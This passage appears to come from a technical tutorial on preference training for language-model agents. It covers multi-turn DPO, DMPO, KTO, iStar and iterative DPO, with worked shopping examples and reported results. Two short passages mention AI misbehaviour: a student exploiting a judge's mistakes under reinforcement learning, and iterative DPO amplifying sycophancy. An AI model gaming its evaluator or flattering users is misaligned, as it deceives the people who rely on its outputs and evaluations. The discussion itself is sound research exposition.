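Most of the gain came from household tasks, and WebShop again improved by only about a point. The method was new both in using groups and in introducing them in order of difficulty. When Gao and colleagues mixed all the groups from the start, the average fell from 67.8 to 65.3 in a separate comparison, so the order of training seems to account for much of the advantage over ETO and IPR.

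Finding the value of so many continuations is expensive. For the smaller student on ALFWorld, collecting the data took these amounts of work:

| Data | Calls to the language model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | About 30,000 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Continuations from single steps | About 750,000 | 6 hours 13 minutes |
| Groups cut by GPT-4o | About 221,000 | 3 hours 21 minutes |

The full method uses all three kinds of data, which adds up to about a million calls. Training took less than half an hour in every case.

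Even then, five continuations give only a rough estimate. Suppose the task succeeds 70% of the time after the expert's group and 50% of the time after the student's. With five tries each, the expert's group comes out ahead in 64% of cases, the two tie in 20%, and the student's comes out ahead in 16%. After dropping the ties, one label in five is wrong, as with a judge that is right 80% of the time. The judge would need only one or two calls for each pair, whereas each of the ten continuations needs several. However, sampling errors are random and become less common with more tries, while a judge may make the same mistake on every pair of the same kind.

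## Choosing the training loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for single replies, but most work on agents applies it to whole trajectories with small changes. The derivation may not hold once an environment responds between turns. The developer also has to decide which tokens count toward the loss and how much weight each turn gets.

### Adding up the turns

Let $h_t$ be the log-ratio for one turn:

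$$h_t = \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

It is positive if the student is now more likely than the reference policy to take that action. A trajectory's log-ratio is the sum over its turns. For a chosen trajectory with $T_w$ turns and a rejected one with $T_l$ turns, the DPO loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}h_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l}h_t^l\Big]\Big).$$

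Suppose that partway through training, the two bacon attempts have these log-ratios:

| Turn | A (chosen) | B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | | −0.3 (the wrong click) |
| 5 | | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0.9 | −0.5 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.14$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.14) = 0.626$, down from 0.693 at the start of training.

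The next update raises the log-probability of each of A's three actions and lowers that of each of B's five, all with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-0.14) \approx 0.047$.

### Masking what the tools return

Each $h_t$ covers only tokens that the student wrote. The training code gives tokens from the shop's pages a special label, usually −100, so that the loss ignores them.

The student and the reference assign different probabilities to the text of a page, so these don't cancel as the shop's true probabilities do. A page may also have hundreds of tokens where a click has a few, so the page probabilities could make up most of the sum. The student could then lower the loss by getting worse at predicting B's pages, without getting better at shopping.

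Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, measured the effect on agents that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading its output, for up to six turns. For each problem they collected 30 attempts and paired a random correct one with a random incorrect one. They used no judge, because they could check the final answer. They did discard attempts that ignored a failed piece of code and still gave the right answer, which suggests that the student had memorised it. After three rounds of this, the students had these accuracies on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition-style problems):

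| Training | Gemma 1.1 7B | CodeGemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 77.5 / 46.1 | 77.3 / 46.4 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 84.1 / 51.0 |
| Then rejection sampling | 79.2 / 47.3 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 84.2 / 52.6 |
| Or DPO without the mask | 81.7 / 48.9 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 85.2 / 53.1 |
| Or DPO with the mask | 83.9 / 51.2 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

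The mask improved results in all eight comparisons, though only by 1.1 to 2.5 points. As one example of how leaving it out can do harm, Xiong and colleagues note that badly written code sometimes produces a long, garbled output, which the student is then trained on too.

DPO mostly made the students more reliable on problems they could already solve. When Xiong and colleagues gave each student more than 16 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, the students did about equally well before and after preference training. On WebShop, by contrast, ETO training achieved more than picking the best of ten attempts. One likely reason is that ETO's chosen trajectories came from an expert, while those of Xiong and colleagues came from the student.

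### When the normalising term cancels

Masking determines which tokens count, but the sum over turns may still be the wrong quantity. In the single-reply derivation, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. With several turns, every state has its own normalising term, and A and B pass through different states, so these terms need not cancel.

Xiong and colleagues start from the goal of earning a high final reward $r(\tau)$ while paying a KL penalty at every turn, and solve it backwards. At the last turn nothing follows, so the problem is the same as for a single reply. The best policy is the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, with a normalising sum $Z(s_T)$. Define

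$$V(s_T) = \beta\log Z(s_T).$$

This is the value of the state: the best expected reward from there, after paying the penalty. One turn earlier, an action is worth the average value of the states it may lead to:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The best policy at that turn has the same form, with $Q$ in place of $r$. Taking logarithms, as in the single-reply case, gives

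$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \beta h_t^* + V(s_t),$$

where $h_t^*$ is the log-ratio of the best policy. Linking these equations from the last turn back to the first gives

$$r(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t^* + V(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right]\Big).$$

The first term is the sum that the DPO loss uses. The second depends only on the task, so it cancels when A and B are compared. The last term measures luck, meaning how much better each observation turned out than the student could have expected.

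**Deterministic environments.** If the same history and action always produce the same observation, there is no luck and the last term is zero. The normalising terms of the intermediate states have cancelled within each trajectory, so the plain sum is exactly right, even when the two trajectories differ in length. This contradicts Shi and colleagues, who argue that a normalising term that depends on the state cannot cancel over several turns. A Python interpreter running ordinary calculations is deterministic, and so is a simulated shop that always shows the same page after the same click.

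**Random environments.** Now suppose that the shop is live and the right bacon is in stock half the time. Two attempts open the same listing. One finds the bacon in stock, buys it and scores 1. The other finds it sold out, buys the closest substitute and scores 0.4. Suppose also that these are the best possible responses and the student already makes them. The average outcome is 0.7, so the luck terms are +0.3 and −0.3. They account for the whole gap of 0.6, so the student's actions deserve no credit or blame. But a judge will prefer the first attempt, and the plain DPO loss will make buying the substitute less likely, even though it was the right action on that page.

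Labelling more pairs of this kind would not remove the bias. Xiong and colleagues show that, with at least 90% probability, the total luck in a trajectory is no more than $4\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance in value that comes from the observation at turn $t$. The bias is small if the random events hardly affect the outcome. Otherwise, a second network can be trained to predict $V$, so that the luck in each trajectory can be estimated and the margin adjusted for it. This makes the method much less simple than DPO, and Xiong and colleagues left it for future work. Pairs that branch from one state avoid the problem if the label compares the average results of several continuations, because good and bad luck then tend to cancel out.

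Developers also use the plain loss in random environments. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on ten groups of tasks, such as twenty questions and Minesweeper. In four of the groups, another language model played the environment, for example by answering the agent's questions. They used the masked sum over turns throughout, and report that the agent learned strategies that carried over to new kinds of task. They didn't compare this loss with a version corrected for luck, so the effect of the bias is unknown.

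### Reweighting the turns: DMPO

Shi and colleagues remove the normalising term in another way. Their loss, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), replaces the KL penalty on the student's actions with one on the states and actions it visits. For a policy $\pi$, the discounted share of visits to a state $s$ and action $a$ is

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

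The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later turns less weight. DMPO counts turns from 0, so turn 1 in the shopping example has $t=0$. The idea of constraining visits comes from imitation learning, where it encourages a learner that has left familiar states to return to them. A constraint on actions alone gives little guidance on how to return.

The new goal is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

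This has the same form as the single-reply problem, so the solution has the same form too:

$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z.$$

There is now a single $Z$ for all states, but it doesn't cancel yet. Adding up discounted rewards over a trajectory gives $\beta\log Z$ a total weight of $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}=(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which is larger for B than for A. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's total by this weight. This step, the length normalisation, leaves one $\beta\log Z$ on each side, so it cancels.

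The remaining task is to compute the ratio of visits. A state is a full history, so only one sequence of actions and observations leads to it. Its probability is a product of the agent's and the environment's factors, and the environment's factors cancel in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)} = h_0+h_1+\dots+h_t.$$

(The formula for $d^\pi$ printed in the paper omits the factor for action $a_t$ itself, but the final loss requires it.) The first turn appears in this sum for every later turn, while the last turn appears only once. Collecting everything that multiplies $h_t$ gives its weight:

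$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\left(\gamma^t+\gamma^{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\right)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The DMPO loss is the plain loss with each $h_t$ multiplied by $\phi(t,T)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bacon attempts have these weights:

| Turn | Weight in A | Weighted log-ratio | Weight in B | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
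| 2 | 0.63 | 0.126 | 0.76 | −0.151 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 4 | | | 0.34 | −0.101 |
| 5 | | | 0.16 | −0.016 |
| Sum | | 0.616 | | −0.169 |

The margin is $0.1\times(0.616+0.169)=0.078$ and the loss is 0.655. This is higher than the 0.626 from plain DPO, but the two losses weight the turns differently, so the higher value doesn't mean the student is worse.

The opening searches now have the most weight. B's vague first search has three times the weight of its wrong click, and the loss pushes against that click only about 35% as strongly as plain DPO does. The change is unhelpful for this pair because the important error came late. Emphasizing early turns makes more sense when one bad opening ruins an attempt, or when the later turns of the rejected trajectory are mostly noise.

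#### Can a policy reach DMPO's optimum?

Shi and colleagues concede that an agent may not always be able to match the visit frequencies in $d^{\pi^*}$. Each state contains the one before it, so the agent can't choose how often to visit each state independently. For example, suppose that the reference policy uses one of two searches, equally often, and then buys. Ignoring the discount, each search and each purchase gets a quarter of the visits. Suppose also that the purchase after the first search earns a reward $r$ with $e^{r/\beta}=3$ and that nothing else earns anything. The formula for $d^{\pi^*}$ then gives that purchase half of all visits and each of the other three actions a sixth. But the agent has to search before it can buy, so it can't make the purchase three times as often as the search that leads to it.

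Environments like WebShop, which give a reward only at the end, can easily produce this conflict. Spreading the same reward differently over the turns might avoid it, but the derivation doesn't show how. Randomness is another obstacle, because the formula may require more visits to pages that the agent reaches only by luck. Shi and colleagues describe DMPO as a good approximation and believe it is exact in many cases. They also write that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimise the goal in multi-turn dynamic environments. In deterministic environments, though, the plain sum can be derived exactly from the ordinary KL penalty. The case for DMPO therefore depends on how well it works in practice.

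#### DMPO in experiments

Shi and colleagues used expert trajectories as the chosen side of every pair. In the first experiment, the rejected side came from a fine-tuned student whose attempts often contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The scores are average rewards out of 100 over three runs:

| Student and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
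|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 64.1 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, DMPO | 66.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 63.7 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 74.5 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B, DMPO | 64.3 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 88.8 |

DMPO did better than DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by a point or two. The largest gap, on familiar ALFWorld tasks with Llama 2, was in DPO's favour. Some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and DMPO has an extra setting, $\gamma$, to tune.

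The second experiment removed the noisy attempts from the rejected side. DMPO's WebShop score with Llama 2 rose from 66.6 to 70.1, a bigger gain than its lead over DPO on the noisy data. ETO, which uses plain DPO and repeats the cycle, scored 69.8. On ScienceWorld, DMPO scored 72.4 on familiar tasks and 61.7 on new ones, compared with 68.5 and 61.1 for ETO. On WebShop, therefore, cleaning the data helped at least as much as changing the loss.

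The best $\gamma$ was small with noisy pairs and large with clean ones. At $\gamma=0.1$, the wrong click in B would have a weight of about 0.001, so the student would learn almost entirely from the first turn or two. In a further test on ScienceWorld, plain DPO got rapidly worse as the noisy rejected attempts became longer, while DMPO held steady. Shi and colleagues attribute DMPO's stability to length normalisation. The low weight on later turns may explain part of it, since an agent that gets stuck repeating an action usually does so late in the attempt.

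### Keeping the chosen trajectory likely

With plain DPO and DMPO, the student can lower the loss while making both trajectories less likely. Xiong and colleagues saw an extreme case in which the students' reasoning collapsed within a few steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, though rates of $2\times10^{-7}$ and $4\times10^{-7}$ worked well. They suspect that once the rejected trajectory becomes very unlikely, the updates against it overwhelm those in favour of the chosen one. Using the student's own recent attempts helps because both trajectories start out reasonably likely.

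Another remedy is to add an imitation term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},$$

where the second part rewards the student for giving the chosen actions a high probability. Tajwar and colleagues do this with $\alpha=1$. Xiong and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
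| Three passes of SFT | DPO, three rounds | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Three passes of SFT | The same, with the imitation term | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps of SFT | DPO, one round | 57.8 | 27.9 |
| 100 steps of SFT | The same, with the imitation term | 61.0 | 30.1 |

The barely trained student still had much to learn from copying correct solutions. For the well-trained one, the extra term seems to have reduced the variety of its attempts, which later rounds needed. In the third round, the average log-probability of the chosen trajectories was −126 with the term and −166 without it, yet the student trained without it was more accurate. A fall in this probability is therefore not enough reason to stop training, although a sudden collapse is.

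### Labels without pairs: KTO

Sometimes a developer has a verdict on each attempt but no pairs. For example, a pointwise judge may have marked 1,000 attempts as success or failure, with only one attempt at many of the tasks. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from such labels directly. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

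For agents, Xiong and colleagues use the summed log-ratio $h(\tau)=\sum_t h_t$, again leaving out tool outputs. Apart from the scaling, their loss for one trajectory is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\tau)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(\tau)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is "desirable"}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-h(\tau))\big)\big] & \text{if the label is "undesirable".}\end{cases}$$

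The reference point $z_0$ is the student's average KL divergence from the reference policy over its attempts. The loss on a desirable trajectory falls as its log-ratio rises above $z_0$, and the loss on an undesirable one falls as its log-ratio drops below $z_0$. Suppose $z_0$ is 0.2 and both $\lambda$ values are 1. Then A's loss is $1-\sigma(0.1\times0.7)=0.483$, and B's is also 0.483, both down from 0.5 at the start. The formula doesn't compare the two attempts, so they could have come from different tasks.

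The $\lambda$ values set the relative weights of successes and failures. For example, with 100 successes and 900 failures, setting $\lambda_D$ to 9 and $\lambda_U$ to 1 would give the two groups equal total weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. When they split DPO's preference pairs into single labelled replies, KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. These experiments covered single replies, not agents.

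DPO and KTO gave similar results for mathematics agents. With the mask, DPO led KTO on MATH by 1.7, 0.5 and 0.8 points for three of the students, and the two losses tied for Gemma 2. KTO's main advantage is that it can use every attempt, even when a student rarely succeeds and so produces few usable pairs. The comparison didn't test this, because Xiong and colleagues gave KTO one correct and one incorrect attempt per problem.

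Unlike a pairwise loss, KTO doesn't cancel $V(x)$, the term for the difficulty of the task. Both attempts in a pair are at the same task, so they differ only in quality. With single labels, a decent attempt at a nearly impossible task counts as undesirable, while a clumsy success at an easy one counts as desirable. KTO's reference point doesn't correct this because it is an average over tasks.

The losses also respond differently to wrong labels. DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the student ranks in the opposite order from the label, which include many of the judge's mistakes. KTO's updates are largest when $h(\tau)$ is near $z_0$ and shrink as $h(\tau)$ moves away from it in either direction. With KTO, the student may therefore learn little from a mislabelled trajectory, but it may also learn little from a correctly labelled one that is hard to learn.

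### Using the pairs to train a reward for each turn

In the methods above, the labels act directly on the student. They can instead train a reward model that scores each turn, and the student can learn from those scores by reinforcement learning. SWEET-RL's critic also gets turn-level scores from trajectory labels, but uses them to build DPO pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, keep updating the reward model alongside the student. Their method, iStar, repeats these steps:

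1. The student makes eight attempts at each task.
2. The environment or a judge scores each finished attempt, and the scores divide the attempts into better and worse ones.
3. A second language model, $\pi_\phi$, trains on pairs of better and worse attempts with the masked DPO loss. Its reference policy is the latest copy of the student, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
4. Each action receives the reward $r_\phi(a_t)=\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$.
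5. The student updates on an advantage that combines the result of the whole attempt with the reward for the turn.

Both parts use GRPO's formula. The mean and standard deviation come from all attempts at the task for the result, and from all turns in those attempts for the turn rewards. The combined advantage is

$$A(a_t)=A^{\text{attempt}}(\tau)+\alpha\,A^{\text{turn}}(a_t).$$

Suppose that A and B are the only two attempts in the group, that A succeeds and B fails, and that the second model gives the log-ratios from the first table. The advantages for the attempts are +1 and −1. With $\alpha=1$, the combined values are:

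| Turn | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 1.65 | −2.09 |
| 3 | 2.09 | −1.22 |
| 4 | | −2.53 |
| 5 | | −1.65 |

The wrong click now gets a push more than three times as strong as the vague first search. Plain DPO pushes equally on both, and DMPO pushes harder on the first search. However, the second model has to learn which turns mattered from labels on whole attempts, and in this example it also penalises B's sensible second search quite heavily.

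Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with pictures in which some moves can't be undone. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. RLOO is a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. GiGPO also gives credit to single turns, by comparing actions taken in identical states. The results are averages over three runs:

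| Training | WebShop, tasks solved | WebShop score | Sokoban, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 47.3 | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 80.1% | 89.3 | 85.6% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 87.6 | 86.3% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 91.2 | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 93.6 | 91.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. iStar added about nine points to RLOO's success rate on WebShop and five on Sokoban, and it reached RLOO's final WebShop score in about half the training steps. It led GiGPO by only 2.4 points on WebShop, where the runs varied by three or four points.

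iStar's results depend a good deal on the details of its design. In single runs on WebShop, it solved 89.1% of tasks. It solved 82.0% when the second model scored individual tokens instead of whole actions, and 81.3% when the turn rewards were added directly to the final reward. With $\alpha$ changed from 1 to 0.5 or 2, it solved 79.7% and 78.1% respectively, not far above the 76.6% for RLOO alone.

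The third test was SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations like those in Kong and colleagues' study, with GPT-4o again scoring each character's success out of 10. On hard scenarios, a Llama 3.1 student trained with iStar scored 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself, compared with 7.92 for GRPO, and 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o, compared with 6.68. Liu and colleagues describe these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%. The first gain is hardly larger than the variation between runs.

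### Direct or indirect?

Liu and colleagues compared the two routes directly on SOTOPIA and report that plain GRPO did substantially better than multi-turn DPO, whether DPO used a fixed set of conversations or fresh ones. The partner's replies are unpredictable, so the bias from luck may have hurt DPO. Reinforcement learning on the final result doesn't have this bias, since lucky and unlucky attempts balance out over many samples. The turn rewards in iStar can still partly reflect luck, because they come from the DPO loss.

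On WebShop, Gao and colleagues' Qwen2.5 student had an average reward of 61.9 after ETO, while Liu and colleagues' student of the same size had 87.6 after plain RLOO. This isn't a fair test of the losses, because Liu and colleagues listed the available actions in the agent's prompt, reported each method's best score during training, and had their students practise far more.

That practice is the main drawback of the indirect route. The WebShop runs used 25,600 attempts (200 steps of 128), whereas a round of ETO needs at most 1,938. The SOTOPIA runs had 800 steps, so a judge had to score about 100,000 conversations, while Kong and colleagues trained their social agent with 1,019 pairs. iStar also needs a second model in memory, although Liu and colleagues found that the attempts took most of the computing time.

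DPO suits a developer who has a fixed set of labels, a slow environment or an expensive judge. In slides on the mathematics agents, Xiong lists easy implementation and stable training as its strengths. Tajwar and colleagues chose DPO because they could collect trajectories on some machines and train on others, though they expected reinforcement learning to give stronger results. More preference pairs may not close that gap. Xiong notes that the best models came after about 30,000 to 50,000 samples, and suggests improving the quality of the data rather than adding more.

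A developer with a fast simulator and a reliable check on the result has good reason to prefer reinforcement learning, with turn rewards if the tasks are long. The choice is harder when the only check is a judge. Reinforcement learning gives the student fresh verdicts at every step, and Liu and colleagues apply no KL penalty to keep it near its starting point, so the student has many more opportunities to find and exploit the judge's mistakes.

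## Repeating the cycle and recognising when it goes wrong

Preference pairs become less useful once the student has trained on them. If the student now clicks the right pack size, it has little left to learn from the old pairs about pack sizes, and the old pairs contain no examples of any new mistakes. Developers therefore often collect fresh attempts and train again.

### The loop

Iterative DPO repeats these steps:

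1. The current student makes several attempts at each task in a batch.
2. The judge labels the attempts, and the developer builds pairs from them.
3. The developer chooses the starting weights and the reference policy for this round.
4. The student trains on the pairs with DPO.
5. The new student returns to step 1.

Online DPO shortens each round to a single batch, so every update uses attempts from the latest student. The same outer loop works with other training methods. In each round, *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) collects conversations from the current model, fits a function that predicts how well a conversation will go after a given reply, and uses that function as the reward for ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning.

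The choice of reference policy in step 3 has a large effect. In the derivation of DPO, the best policy is the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the rewards stay the same and the developer keeps the original reference $\pi_0$, this target stays the same in every round. If the latest student becomes the reference each time, as in ETO, the reweighting accumulates:

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

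If the reference is replaced with the latest policy after each round, three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ aim for the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.033$. Suppose the right click has a reward only 0.1 higher than the wrong one. One round multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.7, three rounds by 20 and ten rounds by about 22,000. Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy in each round, but the odds shift in the same direction. Replacing the reference therefore lets the student keep improving, but also drift much further from its starting policy.

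### Why fresh pairs help

DPO can lower its loss while making even the chosen trajectory less likely, a problem known as likelihood displacement. For example, if training lowers the log-ratio of the chosen trajectory A to −2 and that of the rejected trajectory B to −6, A becomes about 7 times less likely and B about 400 times less likely. The lost probability goes to trajectories that the pairs don't cover. These may include better purchases and attempts that end without buying anything. Sampling new attempts from the trained model shows which kind has become more likely.

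The loss also measures change relative to the reference, so it can fall while the student still prefers the wrong action. Suppose the correct click is "pack of 2", but the reference policy is 100 times as likely to click "pack of 1", and training reduces this to 10 times. Training software that reports the share of pairs with a positive margin would count this pair as correct, but the student would still make the wrong choice about ten times out of eleven. New attempts would contain that mistake, and the next round of training could correct it further.

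Old data can also make training unstable. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which the student trained for many updates on responses from one frozen earlier copy of itself. With loose limits on the size of the updates, the student improved quickly at first and later collapsed. Before the collapse, the updates had repeatedly lowered the probability of the same low-scoring responses. DPO might fail in a similar way, since it can also keep lowering the probability of the same rejected trajectories throughout training.

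### One round against three

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared one-off and iterative DPO on single-turn chatbot replies, using a student model with 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model both labelled the preferences and scored the results, so the experiment treated its scores as the truth.

One-off DPO trained directly on the labelled pairs. The iterative version first used the same pairs to train a separate preference model. In each of three rounds, the student then wrote eight replies to each of a third of the prompts, and the preference model picked the best and worst as a pair. Zhang and colleagues also tested a middle course, called DP3O, which trains on the original pairs but replaces some of the certainty in each label with the preference model's estimated probability. They repeated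 the experiment with 30% and 45% of the original labels flipped. The table gives the average of each student's win rates against two sets of comparison replies:

| Training | Correct labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% | |
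| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |

With correct labels, iterative DPO won by more than nine points but took almost three times as long. DP3O closed about half of that gap without new replies, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having a separate preference model. A developer who uses a capable judge may already have that part of the benefit.

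With 45% of labels flipped, one-off DPO left the student about as good as before training, while iterative DPO made it much worse. The preference model had learned from nearly random labels, and it repeated the same mistakes on every new batch. Choosing the best and worst of eight replies also selects the cases where such a model's errors are largest.

The closest evidence for agents comes from ETO, which improved its agents in only the first one or two rounds, perhaps because most of its chosen trajectories were not newly generated.

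### Label errors that build up

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) flipped a fixed share of labels at random in every round of iterative DPO. Their student was a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, again trained on replies and not on agent tasks. The previous round's student always became the new reference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the student's reply to one from the model before preference training:

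| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The student was still improving in round 3 with correct labels, but it peaked in round 2 when 10% or 30% of labels were flipped. The drop from 61.5% to 59.7% could be chance, since the test had only about 1,000 prompts. But on prompts from a different dataset, the win rate with 10% of labels flipped fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

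Fu and Xue attribute the decline to the changing reference. A student that has learned some wrong labels becomes the reference for the next round, and the loss then discourages the new student from moving away from those errors. They instead use a weighted average of the parameters from all earlier rounds as the reference, choosing the mixture to fit the preference data. At 10% noise, this raised the win rate in round 3 to 68.4%, while a plain average raised it to 63.7%. The weighted average also helped when the labels were correct, reaching 70.8%, so protection from noise can't be its only benefit.

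### Going round in circles

Even a judge that makes no random errors can lead the student back to behaviour it had already abandoned. Suppose the student has three ways of shopping: buying quickly, reading the product page carefully, and comparing several listings. The judge prefers careful reading to quick buying because it catches wrong pack sizes, comparing listings to careful reading because it looks more thorough, and quick buying to comparing listings because it takes fewer turns, so none of the three is best overall.

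Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed what happens when training repeats under such preferences. Their main results are for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a simpler formula for the best policy, and they find similar behaviour for DPO. For one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, the student after the next round is

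$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\eta\,w_k(y)}.$$

Here $w_k(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn at random from that round's samples. The developer controls three settings:

- $\alpha$ is how closely the reference follows the student, from 0 (always the original reference) to 1 (always the latest student).
- $\eta$ is the strength of each update. It is 1 divided by the weight on the KL penalty, so it runs in the opposite direction to DPO's $\beta$.
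- $\lambda$ is the share of samples that come from the latest student. The rest come from a fixed source.

If each option beats the next with probability $0.5+a$, an even mix of the three is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

Suppose the judge picks the favoured option 80% of the time, so $a=0.3$, and the KL weight is 0.1, so $\eta=10$. With the original reference, the left side is 3 if all samples are fresh, and the student keeps moving from one habit to the next. If half are fresh, the left side is 0.75, and a student that starts near the even mix settles there. If the latest student always becomes the reference, any share of fresh samples makes the left side greater than 1, and the student never settles.

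Cycling is easy to miss because each new student can beat the previous one without any overall progress. Comparing every student with the same early checkpoint would reveal it.

When the judge's preferences do form a clear ranking and the latest student always becomes the reference, the student eventually collapses, giving nearly all its probability to the top-ranked response. It then produces no useful pairs. This is harmless if that response is right, but if the judge has ranked the responses wrongly, the student has no alternatives left to learn from.

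To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built small preference tables from human ratings of chatbot replies. They applied their formula 3,000 times to each table, without training a language model. Cycling and concentration both increased with $\alpha$ and with the product of $\eta$ and $\lambda$. These are long-run results, so a developer who stops after three rounds may see little of either. The cycles also came partly from the experiment's design, which picked a quality at random to decide each comparison, so a judge with one consistent rubric might produce fewer.

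*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* proposes treating training as a game in which two players each try to win as many comparisons as possible over all the steps of a conversation, a method that doesn't need one overall ranking.

### Habits that grow

Training a student on its own outputs could strengthen a slight habit, such as flattering the customer, with each cycle. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone, then repeatedly trained each model on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

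| Training in each cycle | Starting weights | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the previous model's replies | The initial model | Rare |
| Fine-tuning on the previous model's documents | The initial model | 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | The previous cycle's model | Reliable, over a wide range of settings |
| DPO | The initial model | Mostly absent |

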